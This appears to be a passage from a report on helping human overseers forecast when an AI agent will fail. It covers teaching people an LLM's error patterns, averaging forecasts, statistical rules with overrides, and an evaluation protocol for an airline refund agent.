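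Feedback was less useful in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), where people predicted an AI's decisions using its explanations. During training, their average accuracy rose clearly above chance only when every explanation was correct, and not when 85 percent were. Perhaps a cue that always errs in the same direction is easier to learn about than one that is occasionally wrong.

An analyst could give the airline supervisor task information on a single page that lists each cue, its validity and a few examples. The agent's overall success rate would not be enough, because it can help her correct the average level of her forecasts but not the weight she gives each cue. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, had 94 people decide whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from an AI that was right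 about 93 percent of the time. They described the AI as 95 percent accurate, described it as 70 percent accurate, or gave no accuracy figure. The AI's help improved performance most when they gave no figure.

An overseer who already knows which cues matter but doesn't weight them accordingly in her forecasts needs to see the weights estimated from her past forecasts, or to let a formula make the forecasts using the weights she states.

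### Teaching where a system fails

Task information can also be rules about the cases an AI system gets wrong. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that finds groups of cases in which people rely on an AI too much or too little, and describes each group in words. Participants tried an example from each group, learned whether they and the AI had been right, and then read the description and the AI's accuracy in that group.

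This training raised participants' accuracy from 77.2 to 82.6 percent when they looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with an AI's help. It made no difference when they answered multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's help: they got 74.4 percent right after training and 75.0 percent without it.

Task accuracy measures forecasting only indirectly, because someone may correctly expect the AI to fail and still not know the answer. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, therefore asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions. They then taught participants the patterns from the earlier study and asked about the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 anticipated the system's failures better after the teaching, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

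This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the study had no untrained comparison group and its participants were doctoral students and their friends. The lessons also made forecasts worse in some subjects. Accuracy in anticipating failures rose from 60 to 92 percent on elementary mathematics but fell from 64 to 12 percent on moral scenarios, apparently because people applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them. In an earlier experiment, *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), only about half of the participants who studied examples could identify where the AI failed. Overseers therefore need practice recognizing which cases a rule covers.

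Stringham and colleagues use two numbers to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the pattern's share of the system's errors, and the error ratio is the number of failures divided by the number of successes within the pattern. Suppose the airline agent fails on 100 of 1,000 refunds, including 30 of the 60 that involve a partner airline. The pattern "partner airline" has a coverage of 30 percent and an error ratio of 1. As a yes-or-no cue, it has a validity of about −0.34.

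Better systems may have fewer error patterns for overseers to learn. On a set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five patterns with an error ratio of at least 0.5 for GPT-3.5, which together covered 37.6 percent of its errors. They found only one for GPT-4o, which covered 11.2 percent.

### Low consistency: checklists, averages and rules

If consistency (R_s) is low and the list of cues is complete, the overseer needs a steadier procedure, such as a checklist that has her look at the same cues every time and write down their values before she forecasts. Evidence on checklists for forecasting AI behavior is lacking, but reducing noise is a sensible aim. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) cites research on a large forecasting tournament in which interventions worked mainly by reducing noise.

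Averaging the forecasts of several overseers also reduces noise, but it keeps any bias they share. Suppose each forecast equals the right probability plus 0.20 of optimism common to all the overseers, plus a personal error with a standard deviation of 0.20. The expected squared distance from the right probability is then:

one overseer: 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.080

average of five: 0.20² + 0.20² ÷ 5 = 0.048

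Averaging five forecasts removes four fifths of the noise but doesn't reduce the optimism, so the error would stay just above 0.040 even with a thousand overseers.

Averaging several overseers' forecasts reduces random error but doesn't correct wrong weights that they share. If five people all had the policy of the overseer in the worked example and made independent random errors, averaging would raise their achievement from 0.26 to 0.32. With correct weights, one overseer would reach 0.46 even if she were no more consistent. Averaging helps more when people weight the cues differently, because some of their mistakes then cancel out. They should forecast separately, since a discussion beforehand could give them all the same error. A fixed rule is more consistent than any average and doesn't take five people's time.

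### Low predictability: better cues or a narrower job

When predictability (R_e) is low, neither training nor averaging can make up for the missing information. The analyst should first compare R_e with the ceiling from repeated runs. If R_e is below that ceiling, adding one good cue can raise it substantially. In the worked example, a new cue with a validity of 0.50, unrelated to the other three, would raise R_e from 0.61 to 0.79.

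An overseer might find such a cue in the database log or in a trial batch of similar requests. An overseer can also question the system. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended an AI workshop asked follow-up questions in 59 percent of the trials where they had accepted a vague prompt, compared with 28 percent for other students.

If no better cue exists, the airline can narrow the agent's job to requests it nearly always handles correctly. The overseer's achievement may then fall, but that doesn't matter much if far fewer requests fail.

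### Combining a person with a rule

The simplest way for an overseer to contribute to a statistical predictor is to code the cues and let the predictor weight them. For example, she might record whether the closing message contains a confirmation number and whether it answers every part of the request. This suits an overseer who reads cues accurately but has low matching or consistency.

Her forecast can also enter the rule as one more cue. *A Novel Hybrid Approach to Contraceptive Demand Forecasting* (2025) cites research suggesting that expert judgment is useful as a model input when statistics alone miss the context. Residual agreement (C) measures how much her forecast would add:

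R² with her forecast = R_e² + (1 − R_e²)·C²

In the worked example, a C of 0.20 would raise the rule's correlation with the outcomes from 0.61 to 0.63, and a C of 0.40 would raise it to 0.69. If C is zero, her forecast adds nothing. This method works without anyone knowing what she noticed, and the regression also corrects her optimism. But if training changes how she forecasts, the analyst has to re-estimate the weights.

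Alternatively, the rule makes the forecast and the overseer may override it. This suits cases with a rare, decisive fact, as in Meehl's broken-leg example, provided that the overseer and the analyst agree in advance on which facts justify an override.

### What overrides are worth

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from bail judges in a large American city, who see an algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to release a defendant. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved alone at the same release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look inaccurate. Overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random.

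The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They had about as much experience as their colleagues but seemed to use private information better. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and less to demographic factors such as race, than the weaker judges did. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predicted little, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offense. An airline supervisor might similarly distrust sound refunds for a week after seeing a bad one.

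Other studies give a mixed picture:

- In the first randomized field trial of a pretrial risk score, described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges followed the recommendation 70 percent of the time. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who hadn't seen it.
- *Better Together?* (2025), a randomized trial in child protection, found that workers with an algorithm made better decisions than either would have made alone.
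- In the face-matching experiments, people often failed to reject the AI's wrong answers. As a group they did not outperform the AI alone, though some individuals did.

Explanations may not help overseers override an AI's mistakes. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) found that people stayed closer to an AI's inaccurate ratings of job applicants when the ratings came with explanations.

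A short record can't identify the best overseers, so it is a poor basis for deciding who may override. An overseer whose overrides are no better than coin tosses still has a 6 percent chance of getting at least 14 out of 20 right. Among five such overseers, the chance that at least one does so is about one in four. The reasons for overrides are easier to evaluate, because an analyst can pool overrides made for the same reason across overseers.

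### Reluctance to use a rule

Overseers may also ignore a good rule. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes two opposite tendencies found in early experiments. In algorithm aversion, people discount an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the human alternative. In algorithm appreciation, laypeople give the same advice more weight when it comes from an algorithm than when it comes from a person.

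*Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) suggests that people turn away from an algorithm because they expected too much of it and doubt that it can learn from its mistakes. If so, telling overseers beforehand how often the forecasting algorithm will be wrong should help. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) instead presents a theoretical model in which workers override a more accurate algorithm because disagreeing with it makes them look skilled. An employer can weaken that motive by judging overseers on the accuracy of their final forecasts.

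People are more willing to use a statistical model's predictions when they can adjust them within limits. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replicated a 2018 experiment on this effect with a new task. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time, and earned more for accurate predictions. They knew that the model's predictions missed by about 80 bicycles on average. When they had to accept these predictions unchanged or do without them, 51.1 percent chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9 percent chose it. Showing people how the model used each cue had no significant effect.

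The average error was 128 bicycles in the group that couldn't adjust the model's predictions, 110 in the group that could adjust them by up to 50, and 100 in a third group that saw every prediction and could change it freely. If the model also missed by 80 on these cases, and people who rejected it were equally inaccurate in the first two groups, then those who rejected it missed by about 179 on average and those who made limited adjustments missed by about 85. Limited adjustments would therefore have raised the error slightly, while rejecting the model would have more than doubled it.

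Participants had not seen the model make mistakes before they chose, so the experiment doesn't show that control overcomes the aversion that follows a visible error. Still, it seems sensible to let overseers freely shift a rule's forecast by up to 10 percentage points and to require a listed reason for larger changes. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* also cites evidence that people make fewer adjustments later if they helped choose the model, which is a reason to involve overseers in choosing the cues.

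### A protocol for five overseers and 200 cases

Suppose the airline has five overseers and an agent that succeeds on about 70 percent of the requests they review.

1. The analyst draws 200 of these requests at random and establishes the outcomes from the database. The latest 80 become the test set.
2. Two people who don't know the outcomes code six cues. The 120 earlier requests then provide 20 cases per cue for a regression.
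3. Each overseer forecasts all 120 alone, as probabilities and without feedback. Twenty requests appear twice, a week apart, to measure inconsistency directly.
4. The analyst computes the lens model statistics for each overseer and settles on one rule, using only these 120 cases. The overseers then learn the cue validities and their own weights, and agree on a list of reasons for overriding the rule.
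5. For each test case, every overseer records a forecast, sees the rule's forecast, and submits a final one with a written reason for any change.

The analyst keeps every version of the forecast, the reason for any change, the time spent and the agent's exact version. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, measures the value of an adjustment as the error before it minus the error after it, on the same cases. It also warns against simply ranking reviewers, because some may receive harder cases, though here all five overseers see the same cases.

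The test might give these invented results:

| Forecast for the 80 test cases | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.210 |
| Single overseer, on average | 0.225 |
| Average of the five first forecasts | 0.190 |
| Rule | 0.150 |
| Rule with the overseers' average forecast as an extra cue | 0.149 |
| Rule after all overrides | 0.156 |
| Rule after overrides for listed reasons only | 0.145 |

The rule beats the five overseers' average by 0.040. If the standard deviation of the difference across cases is 0.16, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 0.075. The overseers' forecasts also add almost nothing to the rule. These results would justify using the rule to make the forecast and keeping overrides for the listed reasons. The gain from those overrides may depend on only two or three requests, so the airline should keep counting them.

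If the interval included zero, the airline could collect more cases, but halving the interval's width would take 320 test cases. It might also accept a rule that is clearly no more than 0.02 worse than the overseers, because coding cues takes less work than having five people forecast. Either way, the overseers should keep watching for kinds of serious failure that did not occur in the 200 cases.

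The analyst should refit the rule after every 100 new outcomes. The overseers should go back to making the forecasts themselves if the agent's version, instructions or tools change, or if the rule's Brier score over the latest 50 checked cases rises above 0.21, which is no better than always forecasting the base rate. They should continue until the rule has passed a test on new cases.

Refitting the rule also requires outcomes for requests it doesn't flag. If overseers check only flagged requests, they will never learn about the failures the rule misses. The airline can avoid this by also checking a random tenth of the unflagged requests and counting each sampled request ten times when it refits the rule.
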